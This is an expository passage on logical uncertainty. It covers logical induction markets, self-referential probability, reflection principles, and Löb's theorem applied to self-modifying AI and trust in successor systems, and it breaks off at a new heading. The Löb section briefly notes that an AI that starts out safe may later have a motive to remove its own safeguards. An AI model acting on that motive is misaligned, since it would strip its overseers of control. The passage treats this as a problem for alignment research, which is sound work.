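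*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes this as a weak version of the Dutch book test: an efficient bookmaker must not be able to win arbitrarily large sums from the reasoner without taking arbitrarily large risks. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues turned this into an exact criterion and proved that a computable procedure meets it.

### Shares in sentences

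Theorems arrive gradually, through what Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. This is a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day, including everything on the previous day's list. In their standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

On each day n, the reasoner also sets a price Pₙ(A) for a share in each sentence A. The share pays one dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.30. The reasoner must both buy and sell shares at the price it sets.

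A trader is a program that takes the day number and returns that day's orders. An order is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including today's. One simple trader compares the prices of A and "not not A". If they are 40 and 55 cents, it buys 0.15 of a share in A, sells 0.15 of a share in "not not A", and keeps the 2.25-cent difference. The two shares always pay the same, so the trade carries no risk and requires no information about what A means. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

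A trader's holdings are its cash and its shares. Most of the shares may be in sentences that nobody has settled, so the holdings can have many possible values. A plausible world on day n is a way of marking every sentence true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on that day's list true. The value of the holdings in a plausible world is called a plausible value. Plausible worlds are close to Hacking's personally possible worlds, and many of them contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet exposed.

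For example, suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Its plausible values are a loss of $5 if both are false, a gain of $5 if one is true and a gain of $15 if both are. Once "A or B" appears on the list, the loss is no longer plausible. The trader is now at least $5 ahead, even if neither A nor B is ever proved on its own.

A trader exploits the prices if its plausible values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

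The criterion allows a trader to win money from a logical inductor, even a million dollars, as long as its gains don't grow without limit.

### Thirty cents for a seven

Suppose each day n brings a new sentence of the form "this far-off digit of pi is 7", where the digit is easy to specify but slow to compute. Suppose the market prices each new sentence at 0.30, and about one in ten is true.

A trader that sells a share receives 30 cents and pays a dollar if the digit is 7. After a thousand settled shares, it has taken in $300 and paid out about $100, for a gain of about $200. If prices stayed at 0.30, its gains would grow without limit.

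The trader also has to keep its possible losses bounded, so it can't sell one share every day. Suppose the deductive process settles the nth sentence on day 2ⁿ. By day 1,000 it has settled only nine sentences, so a trader that sold daily would have 991 open shares. As far as anyone has proved, all 991 digits might be 7, which would cost the trader 70 cents a share, or nearly $694. This possible loss grows without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market, however well it does on average.

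Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a trader that sells one share at a time, waiting until the deductive process settles each share before selling the next. It can still lose money early on, such as $2.10 if the first three digits are all 7. But if 7s keep coming up about one time in ten, its net losses never exceed some fixed amount and its gains keep growing.

The same argument works for any price that stays too high. At 0.15 the seller gains 5 cents a share on average, and at 0.11 it gains 1 cent, which is still enough for unlimited profit. If the price stays too low, a buyer profits instead, gaining 6 cents a share on average at 0.04. So for any margin, the price of the nth sentence on day n differs from 0.10 by more than that margin only finitely many times.

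This depends on the digits being hard to predict, in the sense that no efficient rule for choosing digits, even one that uses the market's prices, can find a group in which sevens are more or less common than one in ten. The Benford test in the previous section relies on a similar assumption. Yuan notes that in 2016 mathematicians had not even proved that each digit makes up a tenth of pi's decimals in the long run, and the assumption here is stronger.

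The example also shows how slow the learning can be. A trader with one open share sells on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, for an expected profit of one dollar in total. It can't sell again until day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Other traders might learn the pattern sooner from digits that are easier to compute, but the criterion doesn't require them to learn it by any particular date.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

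To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to withstand infinitely many traders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues do this by merging them into a single trader and finding prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. The algorithm works as follows:

1. List the traders. Go through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and run each program only for as long as its limit allows. A program that doesn't return valid orders in time makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
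2. Cap the losses. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy scales down any order that could take its losses beyond its budget in some plausible world. It stops trading for good once the original trader's plausible losses have reached that budget.
3. Combine the copies. The kth trader joins on day k, and its copy with a budget of b dollars has its orders multiplied by 2^(−k−b). For example, the third trader's $5 copy has a weight of 1/256.
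4. Find prices for the day at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.
5. Announce those prices, and start again the next day.

The construction uses many budgets because a trader that wins in the long run may first lose an unknown amount. If a trader exploits the market, one of its copies has a large enough budget to survive these losses, and that copy exploits the market too. The weights ensure that all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If one copy's gains are unlimited, the combined trader's gains are too, because that copy's gains are multiplied by a fixed positive weight and the other copies together can subtract at most $2.

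But step 4 limits the combined trader's total gain to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds a dollar. So the combined trader does not exploit the market, and thus no efficient trader does.

Step 4 relies on a fixed-point argument, which uses a rule for adjusting any set of prices for the sentences in the day's orders. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. It then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the rule is continuous and turns every set of prices between 0 and 1 into another such set. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any such rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

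At those prices, the combined trader can only leave a sentence alone, buy it for one dollar or sell it for nothing, and none of these can make a profit. Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a way to find the prices, so the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until the combined trader's gain is small enough in every world.

To see how such a market learns, suppose only two traders trade on a sentence on the list of digits. One orders 0.10 − p shares when the price is p, so it sells at any price above 10 cents. The other has three times the weight and orders 3 × (0.30 − p) shares. At a price of 25 cents, the first sells 0.15 of a share and the second buys 0.15, so their orders cancel and the market settles there. The second trader is buying at 25 cents shares that pay 10 cents on average, so it loses money over many such sentences. Once its plausible losses have reached $5, its copies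 with budgets of up to $5 have stopped trading, and the remaining copies together have 1/32 of its original weight. As its weight falls to zero, the market price falls to 10 cents.

The algorithm has no access to the meaning of the sentences. It receives only reports of the form "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", and it learns only from which traders make money.

### Why orders have to change smoothly with prices

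The fixed-point argument fails if a trader can switch suddenly from buying to selling. Suppose a trader buys one share in Goldbach's conjecture at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more. At 49 cents it buys and gains 51 cents in a world where the conjecture is true. At 50 cents it sells and gains 50 cents in a world where the conjecture is false. No price keeps its gain close to zero in every world.

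The criterion therefore covers only traders whose orders are continuous functions of the prices. Such a trader might buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents, and change its order steadily in between, so that it does nothing at 50. Its orders hardly change when a price moves slightly, as if it could read prices only to a limited number of decimal places. Garrabrant and colleagues build the orders from prices and fractions using only continuous operations: addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that avoids dividing by zero.

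This has little effect when the sentences are about digits or primes, because a trader can make the switch arbitrarily steep. It matters more when a sentence is about its own price, as the next section explains.

### What holds for each sentence in the limit

Every logical inductor has the properties below, whichever algorithm produces it. The proofs show that if a property failed, some efficient trader would exploit the market.

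The price of each sentence converges. If a price instead fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 20 cents per round. The trader doesn't need to predict the swings. It only needs the two levels written into its program, and the list of traders includes one with the right levels. The trader in the proof never has more than one share, because if it kept raising its stakes, buying ten shares in the first round, a hundred in the second and a thousand in the third, its possible losses would be unbounded. The prices of a logical inductor converge for any computable deductive process, including one designed by a troll like Demski's, which could make some reasoners' credences swing for ever by choosing which theorems to show them.

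The limits form a coherent assignment, because a trader could keep profiting from any lasting violation of the rules of probability. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that A and B can't both be true, but the price of "A or B" settles 5 cents below the sum of the prices of A and B. Every day, a trader can buy one share of "A or B" and sell one share each of A and B. Once the proof has appeared, the payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader makes about 5 cents a day without risk.

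The limits are also non-dogmatic, meaning that a sentence has a limiting price of 0 only if the axioms refute it, and of 1 only if they prove it. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence tended to 0. A trader with one dollar could buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, a third at 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but its holdings would grow without limit. In some plausible world every share pays a dollar, so the trader would exploit the market.

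Garrabrant and colleagues also give a lower bound on these limits. If the shortest program that prints a sentence is k bits long, and the axioms do not refute the sentence, its limiting price is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ for some fixed positive C. When k is 100, 2⁻ᵏ is less than 10⁻³⁰, so the bound has little practical effect.

A stronger result covers theories with infinitely many axioms. If a program can list the axioms, and the theory is consistent with everything the deductive process proves, then a logical inductor's limiting prices give a positive probability that all the axioms are true. If each axiom instead had an independent even chance of being true, that probability would be 0.

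### What the prices learn before the proofs arrive

Convergence and coherence in the limit do not distinguish logical induction from Demski's 2012 method. What Garrabrant and colleagues add is a set of guarantees about prices that the market sets before the deductive process settles a sentence. As with inductive coherence, these guarantees are about efficiently written lists of sentences, and concern the nth sentence on the nth day:

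- If every sentence on the list is a theorem, Pₙ(nth sentence) tends to 1. If every sentence is refutable, it tends to 0.
- If several lists are such that the axioms always prove exactly one of the nth sentences true, the prices of those sentences on day n sum to 1 in the limit.
- If the sentences are all decidable, and the true ones are spread with frequency p in a way no efficient rule can predict, Pₙ(nth sentence) tends to p.

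Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the first guarantee with a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. Each individual case can be proved by running the program, but that may take a day for the first input, ten days for the second and a hundred for the third. Yet after some finite time, the market gives a high price on day n to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2", and its lead over the deductive process keeps growing from then on. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

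The second guarantee, which inductive coherence also provides for three lists, extends to more complicated constraints. For example, if a list is divided into groups of seven sentences and exactly three in each group are true, the prices in each group will come to sum to about 3.

The same result holds for theorems further down the list. Any efficient way of skipping ahead produces another efficient list, so the market eventually also gives high prices on day n to the theorem in position n² or 10n³.

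Inductive coherence lacks the third guarantee, so it gives no reason to assign a digit 10% rather than 97%. A more general version of the guarantee lets the frequency vary along the list. In Yuan's example, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime, before any divisibility tests, is about 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. But on a list of ever larger numbers, 1/ln N tends to 0, so any prices that also tend to 0 satisfy the theorem, even if they are ten times too high. The guarantee is therefore much less informative for rare truths than for digits of pi.

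Another theorem concerns calibration, which means that sentences given a probability of 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. If infinitely many sentences on a list of decidable sentences have a price near 0.80, the share of them that are true converges to about 80%, provided it converges at all. The convergence condition is necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list made of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. All the sentences in a block have the same truth value, which depends on whether some far-off digit of pi is even. A price of 0.50 is sensible for each sentence, but after 1,111 sentences, the last 1,000 are either all true or all false, so a reasoner with sensible prices will look badly miscalibrated.

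A logical inductor can price bounded versions of a statement near 1 early on, even if its price for the statement itself never approaches 1. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. For large n, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic gives a price close to 1 on day n to "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic". But its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute that statement (if they are in fact consistent). Similarly, if a program never stops but the axioms can't prove this, the day-n price of "it stops within f(n) steps" tends to 0, while the price of "it runs for ever" stays below 1 even in the limit.

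### What the guarantees do not cover

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the algorithm's running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and tries the possible prices. They describe the running time of logical inductors as "abysmal", and the search for prices alone shows why. If the day's orders involve just twenty sentences, and prices in whole cents are precise enough, there are about 10^40 sets of prices to try. The algorithm may have to check each set against about a million ways of assigning true or false to the sentences.

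Faster hardware wouldn't remove the problem with convergence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence A is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of A.
2. Look for a margin and a day on which A's price is further from 1 than the program's answer allows.

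If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If A is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1 because the limits are non-dogmatic, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide, for every sentence, whether Peano arithmetic proves it, which no program can do. So no logical inductor for Peano arithmetic has a computable bound of this kind that works for all sentences. The argument doesn't rule out bounds for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence may be a good source of open problems.

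The criterion also permits any finite number of mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still satisfies it if we change the prices on finitely many days. For example, we could set every price to 0 on each of the first trillion days.

This matters to anyone who cares about one particular sentence. The digit sentence is the tenth entry on the list "the 10^(10ⁿ)th digit of pi is 7". If those digits are hard to predict, the price of the nth entry on day n tends to 0.10, but that limit doesn't constrain the price of the tenth entry on day 10, or on any other day that humans will live to see. Likewise, if an inductor priced the safety sentence at 0.9 after a year of computing, a price of 0.2 would be equally consistent with the criterion. Someone who relied on the 0.9 would need another reason to trust it, such as the algorithm's record on similar sentences that people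 had already settled.

For any sentence B that is consistent with the axioms, the prices conditional on B form a logical inductor for the axioms plus B, so all the theorems still apply. On early days, however, dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B can give an absurd conditional probability. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%, which Garrabrant and colleagues cap at 100%. This problem goes away in time if B is consistent with the axioms.

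If the axioms refute B, its price tends to 0 and the guarantee becomes empty. Once the deductive process contradicts B, no plausible worlds remain in which a trader could profit, so any prices would meet the criterion. Yet people do reason sensibly about such cases. In 1993 a mathematician could explain that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unexpected kind. The theorem now has a proof, so in formal logic its falsehood implies everything, including that 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor's conditional prices are probably reasonable while the proof is still a long way off, but they have no theorem to support this. They say the problem matters for decision-making, since a program that compares three actions has to work out what would follow from each, although its own code may already determine which one it will take.

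### Defences of an impractical algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues agree that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. That method is uncomputable, but its idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning. The researchers hope logical induction will be useful in a similar way. Unlike ordinary predictors, the traders in a logical inductor only have to find a flaw in the combined prices.

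They also outline an experiment in which someone would pick a narrow field of reasoning, use only very fast traders, and find approximately stable prices with gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks. In 2016 they didn't know whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns. The construction would need little change, since it works with any set of traders that a program can list. Some of the basic sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image rather than arithmetic, so that a single market would handle both logical and empirical uncertainty.

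Another complaint is that nobody can direct a logical inductor to a question. It has no way to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, or to work out which other facts would bear on it. In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield said that one of the most interesting aspects of the field is what gives mathematicians a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, which is often an analogy with something already proved. He objected that logical induction seems to offer very little on this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, answered that market prices do reflect some analogies. If hard sentences in one efficient list are usually true or false together with their counterparts in another, the prices will come to follow this pattern. He added that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making good guesses, some efficient trader presumably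 uses it. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, doubted that many real analogies fit the form of two matched lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. Benson-Tilsen's point about repeatable procedures doesn't help much in practice, because a trader that guesses like a good mathematician may be so far down the list of traders that its weight is negligible for an astronomically long time.

Levine suggests a use in game theory, where two programs that can read each other's source code must each choose whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate has no basis for choosing if its search runs out of time. With a logical inductor, it could act on the current price of "the other program cooperates". The theorems would support this policy only over a long series of opponents, not in a single encounter.

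### From beliefs to choices, and to language models

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of decision problems and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. To count as rational, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations earn the high rewards predicted. Suppose it repeatedly has to choose between 15 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if some far-off digit of pi is 7. If the digits are hard to predict, it learns to value the ticket at 10 cents and takes the 15 cents. As with logical induction, the guarantee covers only an endless series of decisions, so it does not show that any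 particular choice is good.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the idea of a limited bookmaker to language models. It starts from a finite set of English statements with known logical relations, and takes a model's credence in a statement to be the probability it gives to answering "yes". It measures incoherence as the largest profit a trader could guarantee by buying and selling at most one share in total. For example, if the model gives 0.60 to a statement and 0.55 to its negation, a trader can sell half a share of each for a total of 57.5 cents and pay out exactly 50 cents whichever is true, a certain profit of 7.5 cents. The credences must also stay the same when someone rephrases the question or asks it in another language. If one wording gets 0.70 and an equivalent one gets 0.50, a trader can buy half a share at the lower price, sell half at the higher, and gain 10 cents.

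This measure avoids limits, since one can calculate it from a system's current credences. But someone first has to certify which English statements are paraphrases and which ones imply others, and vague wording makes that difficult. The measure also tests only for consistency, so, like Hacking's kind of coherence, it permits a credence of 0.97 in the digit sentence. Prices that stayed at 0.97 along an endless list of hard digits would fail the logical induction criterion, because a trader could keep profiting by selling bets that the digit is a seven.

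## Statements about their own probability

A program computes the prices of a logical inductor, so Peano arithmetic can express statements about them, such as "the price of Goldbach's conjecture on day 100 is below 70 cents". If no program computes a reasoner's probabilities, logicians can add a symbol P to the language and read P(A) as "the reasoner's probability for A". Either way, the language contains a sentence equivalent to the statement that its own probability is below one half, and this sentence limits how accurately any reasoner can know its own probabilities.

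### The probabilistic liar

Arithmetic has no word for "my", but the method Gödel used for his sentence G provides a substitute:

1. Every formula has a code number. Take a formula with an open variable x and write the formula's own code number in place of x. Call the result the formula's self-application. A program can carry out this operation, so arithmetic can describe it.
2. Let F be the formula "the self-application of formula number x has probability below 1/2", and let k be the code number of F.
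3. Putting k in place of x gives the sentence L: "the self-application of formula number k has probability below 1/2".
4. Formula number k is F, and the self-application of F is L. So L is true exactly when P(L) is below 1/2.

L is a probabilistic version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". It is provably equivalent to "P(L) is below 1/2", so a coherent reasoner must give both statements the same probability. Suppose the reasoner also knows its own probabilities exactly, so it gives "P(L) is below 1/2" probability 1 if that is true and 0 if it is false. If P(L) is below 1/2, then P(L) must be 1. If P(L) is 1/2 or more, then P(L) must be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so no coherent reasoner has exact knowledge of its own probabilities.

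*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) shows that even modest self-knowledge can lead to contradiction if the reasoner holds it as an axiom. In the paper's system, the usual addition rules hold and every theorem has probability 1. The paper considers adding the principle that if A has probability 1, then so does "A has probability 1". Let S be a sentence equivalent to "S does not have probability 1". If S had probability 1, then by the new principle "S has probability 1" would too. But that sentence is equivalent to the negation of S, and the addition rules don't allow S and its negation both to have probability 1. The system therefore proves that S does not have probability 1, and so proves S. Since every theorem has probability 1, S must also have probability 1, which is a contradiction.

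1. Suppose P(S) = 1. By the new principle, "P(S) = 1" has probability 1 too. But that statement is equivalent to not-S, so S and not-S both have probability 1, which is impossible.
2. The system has now proved that S does not have probability 1. This is equivalent to S, so S is a theorem.
3. Every theorem has probability 1, so P(S) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

Step 3 applies only if the principle is one of the reasoner's own axioms, so the argument doesn't show that the principle is false for every reasoner.

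Cieśliński and colleagues also examine a version of their system that includes the Gaifman condition. It is consistent, but for some property F it proves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, and also proves that some number lacks F. They consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency".

### Certainty within any margin

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way round the paradox, which Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found. Every sentence keeps an exact probability, but the reasoner knows that probability only to within a margin, which can be as small as one likes. Their reflection principle is that for all fractions a and b,

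if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

If P(L) were 0.4, it would lie strictly between 0.3 and 0.5. The reasoner would be certain that P(L) is below 1/2, and the contradiction would return. The same happens at 0.6, which lies between 0.5 and 0.7. But if P(L) is exactly 0.5, the reasoner is certain only that P(L) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. Each of these intervals extends to both sides of 0.5, so the reasoner can't use the principle to determine whether P(L) is below 1/2. The reasoner can give that statement probability 0.5, which is consistent with P(L) being 0.5. If the principle also covered intervals that include their endpoints, the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the reasoner certain that P(L) is not below 1/2, and P(L) would have to be 0.

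Half the weight goes to models in which the symbol P gives L a value that is below 1/2, but by less than any ordinary positive fraction. Non-standard models can contain such values.

*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* outlines a proof that one assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem (used by the market algorithm) to rules that assign each point a set of points.

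1. Consider all coherent assignments for the language with the symbol P.
2. For any such assignment Q, list every statement of the form "a < P(A) < b" that is true when P stands for Q.
3. Let f(Q) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything on this list. The set is never empty, because we can take a model of the axioms, let P stand for Q in it, and put all the weight there.
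4. Any mixture of two members of f(Q) is also a member. The sets also fit together without gaps: if some assignments converge to Q, and a member of each one's set converges to R, then R is in f(Q). This is where the proof needs open intervals, because a number strictly inside an interval stays inside if it moves slightly.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some assignment P belongs to its own set f(P), so it satisfies the reflection principle.

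For L alone, the rule f maps any value below 1/2 to 1 and any value above 1/2 to 0. At 1/2, it allows every value from 0 to 1, including 1/2 itself. Exact self-knowledge would allow only 0 at 1/2, so no value would map to itself.

A reasoner of this kind cannot be certain that it satisfies the principle. The earlier sentence S is equivalent to "S does not have probability 1". Under the principle, P(S) must be 1, because with any lower value the reasoner would be certain that P(S) is below 1, and so certain of S. A reasoner that was certain of the principle and of its own coherence could follow this argument and become certain that P(S) = 1. But P(S) = 1 is equivalent to not-S, so P(S) would have to be 0.

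The proof also gives no method for finding P, and no program can compute P or any other coherent assignment for arithmetic. In *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat construct a P that is limit-computable. Their definition begins with a search for any proof that P does not have some particular finite list of values. If the search finds such a proof, P takes those values, so a consistent theory can't contain such a proof. As a result, the axioms prove almost nothing about P, which makes it less useful to an agent reasoning about its own beliefs. One reader replied that the agent could instead condition on observations of its own probabilities.

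Other repairs give up single probabilities or fully deterministic answers. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) assigns some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The oracle can answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. The method applies to agents that predict their own behaviour, and programs can approximate it as closely as desired.

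### What the market does with the liar sentence

Logical inductors are computable and handle the liar sentence in a similar way. Let the nth sentence on a list be equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 50 cents as n grows.

If the price stayed at 45 cents, every share would pay a dollar, and buyers would gain 55 cents per share. If it stayed at 55 cents, no share would pay anything, and sellers would gain 55 cents per share. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore win at every price, but the criterion covers only traders whose orders change smoothly with the price. Such a trader neither buys nor sells at some price in between, so the market can settle there. Traders whose orders change more and more sharply push that price closer and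 closer to 50 cents.

Anyone with enough computing power can calculate the day's price exactly and see which side of 50 cents it is on, but no efficient method can find a lasting bias towards either side. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents over time, and it looks to any efficient trader about 80% likely to be just below the threshold.

For other sentences, a logical inductor learns its own probabilities. The introspection theorem covers any efficiently generated list of sentences, with an interval for each. If the nth sentence's probability on day n is inside its interval by more than a small margin, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement that it is inside. If the probability is outside by more than the margin, that statement gets a probability close to 0. Both the margin and the error shrink to zero as n grows. For example, if the nth sentence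 has probability 0.62 on day n for every n, the probability assigned to "its probability is between 0.60 and 0.70" tends to 1. The theorem guarantees nothing for probabilities within the margin of an endpoint, which is where the probabilities of the liar sentences end up.

### Trust in later beliefs

A reasoner that expects to keep thinking also needs a view about how much to trust its later beliefs. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person's credence in A, given that their later credence in A will be 0.9, should already be 0.9. This rule has everyday exceptions. For example, someone who expects to take a drug that will convince them they can fly should not conclude that they will be able to fly.

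Van Fraassen thought the principle uncontroversial if "later" means "now". Cieśliński and colleagues prove that even this version is inconsistent with their basic system. If P(S) = 1, then S is false, so the probability of S given "P(S) = 1" should be 0, but the principle sets it to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove approximate versions for logical inductors. In one, a sentence's price today tends to equal the average of its possible prices on a chosen later date, weighted by the probabilities the market assigns them. If the market gives equal probability to prices of 90 cents and 30 cents on that date, the sentence already costs about 60 cents. Otherwise a trader could profit on average by buying or selling now and reversing the trade later.

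Their self-trust theorem is roughly that

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) is at least p.

Given that a sentence will later cost more than 95 cents, the market prices it now at 95 cents or more, even if its price without that condition is very low. Like the introspection theorem, this holds in the limit along a list of sentences. The condition also has to take effect gradually around the threshold, which allows a sensible exception for a sentence equivalent to "my later price will be below 50 cents". Given that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so its price should be close to 0. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the market prices it at about 50 cents.

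### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

An AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor has to judge reasoning that has not happened yet. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that a system that starts out safe may later have a motive to remove its own safeguards. One cautious design acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe. Löb's theorem (1955) limits what such a system can prove about its successors.

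By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if A has a proof in Peano arithmetic, then A" only for sentences A that it already proves. This may be surprising, since the implication only means that a proof of A in Peano arithmetic guarantees that A is true.

1. Construct a sentence C equivalent to "if C has a proof, then A", in the same way as L.
2. Suppose C has a proof. A calculation can confirm this, so "C has a proof" has a proof too. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of A.
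3. By assumption, if A has a proof, then A. So if C has a proof, then A.
4. This last statement is equivalent to C. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so C has a proof.
5. A then follows from step 3.

If A is a contradiction, such as "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in the paper they announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Suppose an agent must decide whether to build a successor that uses the same axioms and also acts only on proofs of safety. The agent can't predict which actions the successor will consider, so it needs to prove, for every possible action, "if the successor proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can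 already prove safe.

The agent can vouch for a successor with weaker axioms. As a result, according to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), each successor in a chain has a strictly weaker theory than the agent before it. Suppose the original agent has Peano arithmetic and a hundred layers of extra axioms, each stating that the system below it proves only truths. If each successor loses one layer, the hundredth has only Peano arithmetic.

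A machine that edits its own code has the same problem, because it cannot affirm that its current reasoning is sound. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor look for proofs but not act. The original machine could then check each proof, though it would have to approve every action. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, and offers weaker logics that avoid this.

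Löb's theorem can also show that two programs will cooperate when each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Peano arithmetic can prove that if "both cooperate" has a proof, then each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" therefore has a proof. Levine reports that researchers have checked such arguments by computer in the Lean proof language. Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, and Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of A may have to be than the proof of "if A has a proof, then A".

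### What credence adds, and what it leaves open

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Under the self-trust theorem, a logical inductor may give "this design is safe" a probability of 20% today, yet give it 95% or more on the condition that its later probability will exceed 95%. It can therefore rely on a later conclusion that it currently doubts, which an agent that needs proofs can't do.

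A logical inductor can also learn to trust axioms stronger than its own. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, an inductor that starts from Peano arithmetic learns to assign high probability to statements that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from them. For any list of inconsistent theories that can be generated efficiently, it learns to assign low probability to their consistency, even if their shortest contradictions are very long.

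Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of their basic system can prove that everything it proves has probability 1. They leave open whether such an extension could prove the conditional version, that a statement A has probability 1 given that A has a proof.

Small chances of error also add up over many steps. If each of a hundred generations approves its successor with 99% confidence, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the approvals are correct is only about 37%. The self-trust theorem covers a logical inductor's own later probabilities over an infinite sequence of statements. It gives no guarantee about a single decision to switch on a different program, whose goals may also differ.

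Demski and colleagues therefore study trust in decisions as well as in beliefs. They say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. They sketch two theorems for updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before seeing its current evidence. If the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation in advance, and outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because another plan produces the same behaviour without the modification. They find this unsatisfying because a powerful agent could not work out its whole plan in advance, and because a complete plan leaves no later decisions to trust.

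Their other theorem covers an agent that makes each choice separately and so can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, and may get $5 instead of $10. The theorem has to assume that such coordination failures never happen. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because the agent then trusts its later decisions without reasoning about how it will make them.

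## Estimates from the structure of a calculation

A logical inductor learns which traders to trust from an endless series of statements, so its guarantees don't cover any single statement. Mathematicians often estimate a single quantity directly from its definition. They split it into parts, treat the parts as independent, and change the estimate if they notice a relation between them. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this default assumption of independence the presumption of independence. Under it, someone who has estimates of P(A) and P(B) but knows of no relation between A and B should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B).

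### Twin primes below a million

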